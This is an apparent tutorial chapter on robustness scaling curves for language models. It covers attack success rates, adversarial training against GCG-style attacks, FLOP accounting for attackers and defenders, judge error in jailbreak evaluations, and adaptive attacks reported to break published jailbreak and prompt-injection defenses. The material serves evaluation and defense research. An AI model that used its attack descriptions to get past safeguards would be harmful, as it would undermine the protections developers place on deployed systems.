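# Fitting and extrapolating robustness scaling curves for language models

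## What robustness scaling curves are and what they are used to predict

A robustness scaling curve is a formula, fitted to measurements, that gives the success rate of attacks on a language model as a function of the model's size, the resources spent on defense or the attacker's effort. Researchers fit these curves on models small enough to attack and retrain many times, then extrapolate them to models that would be too expensive to study this way or that nobody has built yet.

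Developers now devote a lot of compute to defense without knowing how much robustness the next increase will add. OpenAI trained an automated attacker and used it to harden its production model GPT-5.6. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that the training took compute on the scale of some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs, and they still call robustness "far from solved". A scaling curve should predict whether ten times as much compute would solve the problem or barely improve robustness.

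### The basic terms

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which an attack makes the model give the wrong or forbidden output. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), the first large public study of how this rate scales in language models, counts only the cases that the model handled correctly before the attack, because the attack might not be the cause of a mistake on the others. For example, if a spam filter labels 480 of 500 emails correctly and an attack then makes it mislabel 48 of those 480, the attack success rate is 10%. The 20 emails it had already mislabeled are excluded.

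For a chatbot, the forbidden output is usually an answer the model should have refused to give, and an attack that extracts one is called a jailbreak. No simple rule can determine whether a free-form reply complies with the request, so a judge, usually another language model, decides. If an attack is tried on 200 harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly, and the judge finds that the model answered 30 of them, the success rate is 15% (these numbers are again illustrative).

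Adversarial training is a standard defense in which the developer attacks the model, trains it on the attacked examples with the correct answers, and repeats. In each round of their experiments, Howe and colleagues add 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and train the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean.

Both sides use computation for this, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single arithmetic steps. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word), and reading a token takes about two per parameter. A model with a billion parameters therefore takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train on 300 billion tokens of text, and about 2 × 10¹¹ to read a 100-token prompt.

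A power law is a relation of the form y = a·xᵇ. Multiplying x by a given factor multiplies y by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value of x. When both axes are logarithmic, the relation is a straight line with slope b. With b = −0.5, quadrupling x halves y. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, its average penalty for predicting the next token badly, falls as a power law in parameter count with b of about −0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Halving the loss at that rate would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Small errors in the exponent cause very large errors in a forecast.

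A success rate cannot follow a rising power law for long because it cannot exceed 100%. One solution is to use the logit, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which maps a rate p between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded scale. In base ten, a rate of 1% has a logit of about −2, 50% has a logit of 0, and 99% has a logit of about +2. A fall from 10% to 1% covers about three times as much of this scale as a fall from 60% to 40%, so the logit is useful when the rare attacks that still succeed matter most.

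### Three horizontal axes that are easy to confuse

"Robustness improves with scale" is ambiguous because the horizontal axis of a robustness scaling curve can show at least three quantities. Model size is the number of parameters. Defense compute is the number of FLOPs a developer uses for adversarial training, including the search for adversarial examples. Attack effort is the number of attempts, or the amount of computation, money or working time, that an attacker uses on one target.

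Attack success generally falls with defense compute and rises with attack effort, but it has no consistent relationship with model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) sorts published trends by whether results get better or worse as models grow. For jailbreaks and adversarial robustness, it lists larger models that could be broken with shorter attacks, larger models that were harder to break, and families from 7 to 70 billion parameters in which size did not matter.

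People often use a result on one axis to support a claim about another. Canale points out that the regular laws cited for jailbreaks are laws in attack effort, not model size. The best-known one comes from Hughes and colleagues in 2024. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) recounts their finding that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts per prompt. This law describes how much more often an attacker succeeds against the same model by making more attempts. It has no term for model size, so it can't predict how robust a larger model will be. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the relation is not a clean power law, and that an apparent change of regime at very many attempts may come from the limited number of test prompts.

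Leaving out attack effort also misleads. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models, one that complies with a harmful request at once and one that refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both a 100% attack success rate. In the paper's measurements on three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, how much model size mattered depended on the attack. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the compute needed for 50% success by a factor of about 20 for an attack that searches with the model's gradients, but only 2.8 for one that uses ready-made templates. Much of the twentyfold increase presumably arises because the larger model has 14 times the parameters and so takes more compute to run.

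The choice of units can even reverse a trend. In a preregistered reanalysis of Howe and colleagues' public data on spam classifiers, Canale estimated how much defense is needed to reduce attack success to 10%. That amount grows as the 0.60 power of model size when measured in FLOPs, but shrinks, with an exponent of −0.42, when measured in training examples. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times the compute but fewer than half the examples. Whether larger models are "easier to defend" then depends on whether compute or attacked examples are the scarce resource.

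### Floors and ceilings

The phrase "levels off" causes similar trouble, because it is bad news on one curve and good news on the other.

The curve of attack success against defense compute slopes down. If it levels off above zero, that level is its floor, and more adversarial training no longer helps. With an illustrative floor of 3%, attacks would still succeed on three test cases in a hundred, however much compute the defender used. The curve of attack success against attack effort slopes up. If it levels off below 100%, that level is its ceiling, and extra effort no longer helps the attacker. With a ceiling of 40%, 60 cases in a hundred would withstand any amount of that attack.

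Studies of image classifiers usually plot robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still gets right, so the defender's curve is inverted relative to a plot of attack success. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) predicts that robust accuracy will plateau near 90%. This ceiling on robust accuracy is equivalent to a floor near 10% on attack success.

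### What people ask of a fit

A robustness scaling curve can be used to predict whether attack success will keep falling toward zero as defense compute grows or level off at a floor. If a service faces a million attacks a day and the floor is 1%, for example, 10,000 attacks will succeed daily however much adversarial training the developer does. The developer would have to change the method or put something else between the attacker and the harm. Even without a floor, attack success may fall too slowly to help. If it starts at 10% and falls with defense compute at an exponent of −0.1, getting to 1% takes ten billion times the compute. Over any range that a laboratory can measure, a decline this slow looks much like a true floor.

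Robustness scaling curves can also help predict whether attackers or defenders gain ground as both use more compute. Neither side's curve is enough alone, so Howe and colleagues plot the attack compute needed to reach a fixed success rate against defense compute, which gives a constant-success line. If the line's slope on logarithmic axes is 0.5, a defender who quadruples compute forces the attacker only to double it, so the attacker gains ground when both grow at the same rate. At a slope of 1, they stay level. The measured slopes were below 1 at every model size, though larger models shifted the line in the defender's favor. If that shift continues, the advantage should pass from attacker to defender at some model size or level of compute, but Howe and colleagues write only that defense "might" have the advantage in the long run.

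Canale reports an exponent of 0.60 with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78, which is respectable for data of this kind, but the largest model in the fit has only 2.6 billion parameters. For a model a thousand times larger, an exponent of 0.60 implies that the defense compute needed rises by a factor of about 63. The two ends of the interval give factors of 18 and 219. This range assumes that the line stays straight for three more orders of magnitude and that a result about spam classifiers carries over to assistants. The fit can't establish either assumption, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

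### How the field got here

Results from before 2025 are dated because they concern image classifiers or language models several generations old. They matter here for the methods and ways of thinking that came out of them.

Robustness scaling curves are modeled on the 2020 work of Kaplan and colleagues on language model loss, in which some trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. That work made it normal to measure small models, fit a power law and use it to predict how a large one would perform. Kaplan and colleagues also cautioned that the trends had to flatten before loss reached zero, even though they showed no sign of doing so. This caution applies even more strongly to attack success.

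Two years later, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) provided an early comparison of attacks across model sizes. In the study, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get bad behavior out of Anthropic's models at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses of the kind people prefer, became harder to attack as they grew. The three other types, including plain language models, showed a flat trend.

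That finding rests on a harmlessness score computed by another model. When Ganguli and colleagues used the attackers' own ratings of their success instead, they found no clear trend with size. People also didn't agree well on what counted as a success. When reviewers re-rated a sample of the transcripts, agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even with a more reliable measure, three model sizes would be too few to test a curve, because a power law with a floor has three adjustable numbers and can pass exactly through almost any three points that fall and flatten.

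The first explicit scaling laws for adversarial training were for image classifiers. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 classifiers to extrapolate how much compute future robustness would require. They found an exponent of only 0.01 for robust accuracy, so ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.02. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) predicted that robustness would plateau and estimated that matching human performance on one small-image benchmark would take around 10³⁰ FLOPs.

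In July 2024, Howe, Zając and colleagues published *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a preliminary report from the Berkeley research group FAR.AI and the first systematic study of robustness scaling in language models. Larger models responded better to adversarial training, but the researchers found no clean formula relating model size to attack success, as the loss curves do for size and loss. This was possibly because their models spanned only about two orders of magnitude in size, or because the success rate saturates near 0 and 1. Models of different sizes also seemed to plateau at different levels, though the researchers warned that the small models had received far less training compute than the large ones.

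The full study, presented by Howe and colleagues at ICML in July 2025, widened the range of model sizes to three orders of magnitude, plotted attack compute on its own axis and used the logit of attack success. Attack success now followed smooth trends in attack compute, but its relation to model size alone stayed noisy. The training procedure also changed, with the smallest models going through as many as 60 rounds. With this longer training, attack success fell below 5% for models of every size.

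## Measuring attack success at several model sizes

For each point on a robustness scaling curve, researchers attack a model of a given size on a few hundred test cases and count the successes. The count depends on which cases they include, how hard they attack and who decides what a success is. If any of these changes with model size, it can bend the curve as much as a real change in robustness would. The study by Howe and colleagues is a good example because its appendices give nearly every setting.

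### Models, tasks and attacks

Most of the points come from Pythia, a family of ten open models built for research on scaling. All ten were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ almost only in size. Howe and colleagues also used Qwen2.5, a stronger and more recent family, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They estimate that the smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion, so differences between sizes could also come from the training text.

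The researchers turned these models into classifiers by replacing the final layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels. They then trained each model for three passes over 20,000 labeled examples. The new layer is smaller, so the Pythia classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, compared with 14 million to 12 billion for the original models.

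Attack success is easier to measure across model sizes with classifiers than with chatbots. An attack either flips the label or doesn't, so nobody has to judge a free-form reply, and even a tiny model can do the task. The study's one generative task was StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that the model should refuse. Only the Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more refused over 90% of them before any attack, so a study of chatbots alone would have had only three usable sizes.

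The table lists the six classification tasks, with the lowest accuracy that Howe and colleagues report for the smallest and largest Pythia models before any attack.

| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy at 7.6M | Accuracy at 11.6B | GCG iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 10 |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% | 10 |
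| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% | 10 |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% | 2 |
| Helpful | Which of two assistants is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% | 2 |
| Harmless | Which of two assistants is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% | 2 |

The study used three attacks that each add a short string of tokens to the text. RandomToken, the baseline, tries random strings. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) searches using the model's gradients, so it needs access to the model's weights. BEAST searches without gradients. An attack's strength is the number of iterations it is allowed. GCG attacks each test case separately, which makes it much more effective than searching for one string that works on every test case.

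GCG ran for ten iterations on some tasks and only two on others, as the last column of the table shows. Howe and colleagues varied the attack strength because a single setting would have left attack success on some tasks near 0% or 100%, where differences between model sizes disappear.

For most classification results, the researchers trained at least three models with different random seeds and plotted the median attack success rate, with a band from the lowest run to the highest. With three runs, this band has only a 75% chance of containing the median across all possible seeds.

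### Which cases count

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of some underlying quantity. Two rates are comparable if they estimate the same quantity and both measurements are valid. A common mistake in attack studies is equivalent to comparing three-year survival under one drug with two-year survival under another. On a scaling curve, the test cases, the attacker's resources and the definition of success have to stay fixed while the model's size changes.

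Howe and colleagues meet this condition within each task, since every model size faces the same number of iterations. The number differs between tasks, which doesn't affect comparisons between model sizes on the same task. It does mean that success rates can't be compared across tasks, because a 20% success rate on IMDB after ten iterations and a 20% success rate on Harmless after two do not indicate equal robustness. The size results hold the number of iterations fixed but let the attacker's compute grow with model size, because each iteration runs the model. Ten iterations against the largest Pythia classifier take about 1,500 times as many FLOPs as ten against the smallest.

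The filter that leaves out cases the model already got wrong also makes the attack success rate measure the same thing at every model size. If an attack had no effect on IMDB, the smallest classifier would still get 13.9% of the attacked reviews wrong, and the largest 4.5%. Without the filter, the largest would look about three times as robust.

The filter also shrinks the sample more when the model is weaker. On Helpful, a model with 60.9% accuracy leaves about 305 of 500 test cases. With two labels, that accuracy is also not far above guessing. In many of the remaining cases, the model presumably only slightly favored the right answer, and a small perturbation would flip it.

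For chatbots, the filter can exclude most of the harmful answers. The smallest Qwen2.5 model refused only 55.6% of the StrongREJECT requests before any attack, and the largest refused 98.1%. If an attack broke half of all refusals on a set of 100 requests, a small model that initially refused 56 would answer 72, and a large one that initially refused 98 would answer 51. The filtered attack success rate would be 50% for both. That rate correctly measures how well their refusals withstand the attack, but the unfiltered rate is also needed to show how often the models give harmful answers.

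The count is also accurate only if the added tokens leave the right answer unchanged. Two tasks are designed so that this is always true, and for the others the researchers checked a random sample by hand.

### What size alone does

Without adversarial training, the effect of model size depends on the task. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. A team that tests only one task, or only part of the size range, could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how size affects robustness.

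The results for Qwen2.5 were no more consistent. Larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and the trend on Helpful was unclear. The differences between sizes were also smaller than for Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes, and suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set, much of it generated by larger models, also contributed.

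On StrongREJECT, unlike the other tasks, attack success fell steadily as the models grew. The chatbots tested had already gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues believe that attack success fell because larger models learn more from each safety example. This explanation fits their adversarial-training results, but it remains a conjecture because they did not test the same chatbots without safety training.

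The trend also depends on the attack, as it did in the compute figures from Ehghaghi and colleagues. With 200 harmful requests and ten steps per request, GCG's success rate against the Qwen2.5 chatbots fell from 99% at 0.5 billion parameters to 81% at 3 billion and 73% at 7 billion. The rate fell less for an attack that uses ready-made templates (99%, 98% and 94%) and for one in which another language model rewrites the request (99%, 97% and 97%).

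A real attacker would pick whichever method works best. The highest of the three rates at each size is 99%, 98% and 97%, so the best attack's success rate barely changes. The GCG curve alone would make the 7-billion-parameter model look much more robust than it is against an attacker who can switch methods. Size may still affect the best attack, because all three rates are so close to 100% that they could hide a real difference. Repeating the comparison with fewer steps would be useful.

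The effect of size becomes more regular once the models have gone through adversarial training.

### The adversarial training loop

Howe and colleagues start with the finished classifiers and an empty pool of attacked examples. Each round with GCG as the training attack goes as follows.

1. They attack 200 examples from the training set, optimizing each attack against the current version of the model, and add the results to the pool.
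2. They put together 1,000 examples for training. Up to 800 come from the pool and the rest from the 20,000 clean examples, so the first round has 200 attacked examples and the fourth has 800.
3. When the pool outgrows 800, they draw from it at random but favor examples that are recent or that the model still gets badly wrong.
4. They train the model on the 1,000 examples and save a copy.
5. They increase the attack's strength for the next round, from about 8 iterations at the start to 64 at the end.

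Step 5 is necessary because the model soon learns to resist an attack of fixed strength. The search then stops finding successful attacks, and the model has little left to learn from.

Afterward, the researchers tested the saved copies on 500 clean and 500 attacked examples. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, even though the test attack ran for 128 iterations, twice the maximum used in training. Accuracy on clean examples usually held steady or improved.

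Larger models needed fewer rounds but more FLOPs to reach a given attack success rate. All sizes improved at about the same rate, so larger models kept any initial advantage but did not extend it.

Part of this result follows from how the experiment allocates compute. The researchers wanted to use similar amounts at each size, so they gave the smallest models 60 rounds of training and the largest 5. But one round for the largest classifier still takes more compute than all 60 for the smallest, so their curves don't overlap when plotted against compute.

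The comparison by rounds is also confounded by attack strength. Each model's attack strength climbs to 64 iterations over its own total number of rounds, so it rises faster for models trained for fewer rounds. By the fifth round, the largest model trains against attacks of 64 iterations and the smallest against attacks of about 13. Larger models may well learn more per example, as Howe and colleagues conclude, but they were also getting harder examples. Raising the attack strength on the same schedule for every model size would separate the two explanations.

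The horizontal position of a point can also be wrong. Howe and colleagues found a bug that sometimes undercounted FLOPs for the 11.6-billion-parameter model when it ran on several GPUs, and they corrected the affected plot by hand. An error for this model, the largest, is particularly troublesome because a misplaced point at the end of the line changes the slope of the fit the most.

### Judge error

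In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli tested how much the choice of judge matters by making 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Two automated judges scored the same responses. Granite Guardian, a small safety model, flagged 4.4% of them as harmful, while the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, flagged 0.3%. Switching judges therefore changed the measured success rate by a factor of about 15.

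Biroli then labeled 500 of the responses by hand, without seeing the verdicts. Only 14% of the responses Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged.

One way to correct each judge's rate is to multiply it by the share of its flags that were right, which gives about 0.6% for Granite and 0.2% for HarmBench. These rates still differ because HarmBench misses more harmful responses. Of the harmful responses that at least one judge flagged, Granite flagged 85% and HarmBench 30%. Dividing by those shares brings both estimates to between 0.7% and 0.8%, so they appear to agree.

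It leaves out the harmful responses that neither judge caught. Both judges passed 3.8 million responses, and Biroli labeled 96 of these and found 3 harmful. If 3% of the 3.8 million are harmful, the judges together missed about 120,000 harmful responses and found about 29,000. The true success rate would then be near 4%, close to Granite's original figure even though most of Granite's flags are wrong. With only three harmful responses in the sample, the harmful share of the responses both judges passed could be anywhere from 1% to 9%. The audit shows that both judges are unreliable, but it can't establish the true success rate. It also covers only one model and one person's idea of harm.

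When successes are rare, false alarms distort a scaling curve in a particular way. Suppose a judge catches every harmful response but also flags 1.4% of harmless ones, which is about the rate at which Granite flagged responses to the 20 hardest requests. Almost all of Granite's flags were false. Biroli checked a sample of 97 responses that Granite had flagged and HarmBench had not, and 2 were harmful. The following numbers are illustrative.

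| True success rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11.3% |
| 1% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |

The defender has cut the true attack success rate by a factor of 100, but the reported rate has fallen by a factor of less than eight and is about to level off at 1.4%. A curve fitted to the right-hand column would show a floor caused entirely by the judge's errors.

Repeated attempts make this worse, because one false alarm is enough to count a request as a successful attack. At a false alarm rate of 1.4% per response, a model that never gives a harmful answer would appear to have failed on half of all requests after 50 attempts and on 94% after 200.

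*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a broader audit that used 6,642 human labels of responses from four open models under five attack methods. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four common judges did only slightly better than chance.

The title overstates the problem somewhat. The researchers sent a response to human labelers only if another automated judge had flagged it. This removed the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and left responses that were either truly harmful or wrongly flagged. The near-chance accuracy applies only to these harder cases. The result is still serious, because these cases determine the success rate once most attacks fail.

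The audit's more important finding for scaling curves is that judge accuracy varied with the model under attack. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave to plain harmful requests, and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. On average, responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge. Suppose that attacks truly succeed 20% of the time at every size, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of the small model's harmless responses and 5% of the large model's. The reported success rates would be 28% and 24%, an apparent trend with model size that comes entirely from judge error. The audit covered only four models from three families, so it can't establish how judge error changes with size in general, but it gives good reason not to assume that the error is constant.

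Judge error can also change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that makes many attempts and keeps the best had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

Adding more judges doesn't solve this, because the judges often made the same mistakes and even a unanimous verdict could be wrong. It helped more to require several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, or to keep only the requests that judges handle consistently. Keeping the best 41 requests raised average accuracy to 70%, which is still imprecise. The correction for false alarms also works only if someone has labeled a sample for each combination of model and attack. For a scaling curve, someone has to label responses by hand at every model size, including some that the judge did not flag.

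### Rates near 0% and 100%

Suppose a model has had enough adversarial training that an attack fails on all 500 test cases. The measured success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in 500 trials is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p ≈ 0.006. Any true rate up to about 0.6% therefore has at least a 5% chance of producing no successes in the test.

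This 95% upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 test cases with no successes, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. For a service that faces a million attacks a day, zero successes in 500 trials is compatible with 6,000 successful attacks a day.

A small number of successes also gives an imprecise estimate. Ten successes in 500 attempts is a rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.1% to 3.6%. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, and Howe and colleagues compare attackers with defenders at a success rate of about 2%. Running three seeds helps average out random variation between training runs, but if all three models are tested on the same 500 cases, the results don't amount to 1,500 independent trials.

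Zeros also cause trouble when researchers fit a curve. The logarithm and logit of zero are both undefined, so a point at zero can't appear on either kind of plot. Dropping these points removes the most robust models from the data and makes the defense look worse than it is. Replacing each zero with a small number such as 0.1% makes the fit depend on an invented value. It is better to fit a binomial model to the counts. "0 out of 500" is then a valid observation, which rules out high rates but gives little information about how low the true rate is.

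The same problem occurs at the other end of the scale. In the experiment by Ehghaghi and colleagues, GCG's success rate fell by 26 percentage points between the smallest and largest model, and the template attack's fell by 5, so size appears to matter five times as much for GCG. On the logit scale, it matters only about twice as much, and even that ratio is doubtful because the interval for GCG at the smallest size is 99% plus or minus 1 point, which includes 100%, where the logit is infinite.

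An attack success rate near 0% or 100% mostly means that the attack was too weak or too strong for that model. Howe and colleagues avoided this by choosing a different attack strength for each task. This is harder to avoid across a wide range of defense compute, because an attack weak enough to fail sometimes against an undefended model may almost never succeed after adversarial training. Testing several attack strengths at every model size solves the problem but requires many more experiments.

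### Attacks that ignore the defense

All of these statistics describe the attack that the researchers ran. Someone who tries a different one may do much better.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Many had tested against a fixed list of known attacks, or against a generic automated attack with little compute. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and used a large budget, and their success rate was above 90% against most of the 12.

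Three of the defenses trained the model on attacked examples, so they are the most relevant to scaling curves for adversarial training. For one of them, MetaSecAlign, the reported attack success rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but an adapted attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against another, Circuit Breakers, the adapted attack succeeded every time.

Including a point that is off by this much makes the fit worse than leaving it out, and no confidence interval would reveal the error. Testing MetaSecAlign on ten times as many fixed attacks would have narrowed the interval but left the estimate at about 2%.

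Automated attacks, even adapted ones, may miss some vulnerabilities. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the defenses, the automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favors the humans because hundreds of people could attempt each scenario, but a defender faces many attackers too.

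Adversarial training may still be useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on fixed or weak attacks. They note that adversarial training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when the attacks were optimized inside the training loop. Howe and colleagues do this by searching for new attacks against the current model in every round. They also optimize the test attacks against the model they are testing, so their success rates are more credible than those from a fixed list of attacks.

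These rates still measure only one kind of attack. GCG adapts its tokens to the model but never changes its general approach. The models' learned robustness carried over only partly when Howe and colleagues moved the added tokens to another part of the text. A human attacker who understood the defense would have more options. The measured rate for any model is therefore best read as a lower bound on the strongest attacker's success rate.

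A weak attack makes a model look too robust, and a judge that raises false alarms makes it look too vulnerable. These errors cannot be counted on to cancel, since they have unrelated causes and may change differently with model size. Nasr and colleagues dealt with false alarms by checking every successful attack by hand. This is practical for 12 defenses, but much less so for a scaling study that tests dozens of saved models at several attack strengths each.

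They also didn't record how much compute each attack took, which a scaling curve needs. Their experiments tested whether each defense could be broken, assuming an attacker with plenty of compute. A success rate of 96% could therefore mean that the defense made the attack no harder, or that it made the attack take a thousand times more compute and the researchers used that much.

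## Putting attacker and defender effort on a common scale

A defense that attackers eventually break may still be worth having if it makes the attack take much more effort. To judge whether it does, researchers have to measure the effort of both sides, ideally in the same unit. FLOPs are the usual choice because developers already measure training in them, and they can also measure the compute an automated attack uses to run a model. FLOPs work less well for human attackers, so other studies measure effort in attempts, dollars or working hours, or use the attacker's capability instead.

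### Counting FLOPs

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs, according to Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb. The forward pass, in which the model processes the text and produces an output, uses 2ND of these, because each parameter is involved in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which computes how the error in the output would change with each parameter, uses the other 4ND. It needs twice as many because it computes gradients for the values that pass between layers as well as for the parameters.

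Howe and colleagues use these approximations for both defense and attack compute. For defense, they log the forward and backward passes used in each round for training and for the search for attacked examples, then convert them to FLOPs. For attack, they total the compute used to attack the whole test set and divide by the number of examples, because they want to know how much compute an attacker would need for one chance of breaking the model.

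The search probably accounts for nearly all of the defense compute. In each iteration, GCG tests 128 candidate changes with a forward pass each, then runs one forward and one backward pass for the gradient. Together these take about as much compute as 131 forward passes. Attacking 200 examples for 8 iterations, as in the first round of adversarial training, therefore takes the equivalent of about 210,000 forward passes, while training once on 1,000 examples takes the equivalent of 3,000. The search uses about 70 times as much compute as the training in the first round, and about 560 times as much in the last round, which has 64 iterations. These ratios are smaller if the software avoids recomputing the unchanged part of each text, but the search should still use most of the compute.

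Most of the defender's compute thus goes to attacking its own model, and a more efficient way to find attacked examples would reduce the total almost in proportion. Howe and colleagues mention methods that use less compute than GCG because they perturb the model's internal activations instead of searching for text. They think such a method might change the slopes in the defender's favor. But if it only reduced the compute for every search by the same factor, the constant-success line would shift without changing its slope.

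### Dividing by pretraining compute

In many of their plots, Howe and colleagues express attack and defense compute as a fraction of the model's pretraining compute. Ten iterations of an attack take more FLOPs against a larger model, but pretraining that model also takes more. Every Pythia model was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10¹² × N FLOPs for a model with N parameters. The attack's compute is also proportional to N, so on texts of the same length, ten iterations take the same fraction of pretraining compute at every model size.

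For Pythia, the fraction is therefore proportional to the number of iterations. It shows whether attacking a larger model takes more iterations, whereas raw FLOPs show whether it takes more compute. Attacks on larger Pythia models needed more iterations to reach a given success rate, so these models were harder to attack on both scales. Attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of iterations, so attacking the larger ones took more compute only because larger models take more compute to run.

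The researchers also used the cancellation to correct the undercounted FLOPs of the 11.6-billion-parameter model, rescaling its attack compute until the fraction matched that of the other sizes. This is reasonable, but it means the horizontal position of those points is assumed rather than measured.

Dividing by pretraining compute is misleading when models were pretrained on different amounts of data. The token counts for individual Qwen2.5 sizes are not public, so Howe and colleagues estimated them by assuming the same proportions between sizes as in the earlier Qwen2. This gave 18 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the others. If these estimates are right, the same number of iterations takes a 42% smaller fraction of pretraining compute for the smallest model than for the others, so the smallest model would look easier to break even if all sizes withstood the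 same number of iterations.

The distortion is much larger between families. The same attack uses a 35 times smaller fraction of pretraining compute against a Qwen2.5 model trained on 10.5 trillion tokens than against a Pythia model of the same size, even if the two models are equally robust. Comparisons across families therefore need raw FLOPs or iterations, and so do comparisons across generations, since developers tend to train newer models on more text.

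### One defense, many targets

Pretraining a Pythia model with a billion parameters takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Adversarial training with 0.001% of that compute takes 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, which is ten times as much as an attack that uses one millionth of the pretraining compute (1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs).

For Pythia on Spam, Howe and colleagues found that an attack using 0.0001% of pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

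Whether a defense justifies using as much compute as ten attacks depends on how many targets the attacker has. The defender uses that compute once to cover every input the model receives, while GCG has to start again for each target. The next table continues the example with illustrative numbers of targets.

| Targets attacked | Attacker's total (FLOPs) | Attacker's total relative to the defender's |
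|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 100,000 |

At a million targets, the attacker's total effort equals the effort of pretraining the model. A spammer who needs to get a million emails through a filter is in this position. The first row describes someone who wants a single dangerous answer from a chatbot, so the defender's large advantage at high volume is irrelevant to that attacker.

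Compute per success is more informative than compute per attempt. Before adversarial training, an attacker who moves on after each failure uses 1.8 × 10¹⁵ / 0.5 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per success. Afterward, at a success rate below 10%, the attacker needs at least 1.8 × 10¹⁶. Each success therefore takes at least 1.4 × 10¹⁶ more FLOPs, and after two successes the extra compute exceeds what the defender used for adversarial training. This assumes that attackers don't change their method in response.

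The comparison changes again if one attack works on many targets, because the attacker then uses a large amount of compute once and a small amount for each target. Suppose, for illustration, that finding a reusable attack takes 1,000 times as much compute as a single-target attack, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and that each use takes one forward pass over 300 tokens, or 6 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. Over a million targets, this averages about 2.4 × 10¹² FLOPs per target, 1/750 of what separate attacks would take. Both sides now use compute mainly once, so a larger number of targets no longer favors the defender.

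Attacks of this kind on chatbots are called universal jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on testing at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares one to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information. A universal jailbreak keeps working until the developer notices and fixes the weakness, and then both sides have to spend effort again.

Adversarial training uses compute once, but a complete set of safeguards also uses compute on each request. Many defenders run a second model that monitors requests and responses, including the harmless ones. An illustrative monitor with a billion parameters uses 2 × 10¹² FLOPs to read a request and response totaling 1,000 tokens. At a million requests a day, this adds up to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs daily, over 100 times the total compute used for adversarial training in the example.

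### Risk-compute curves

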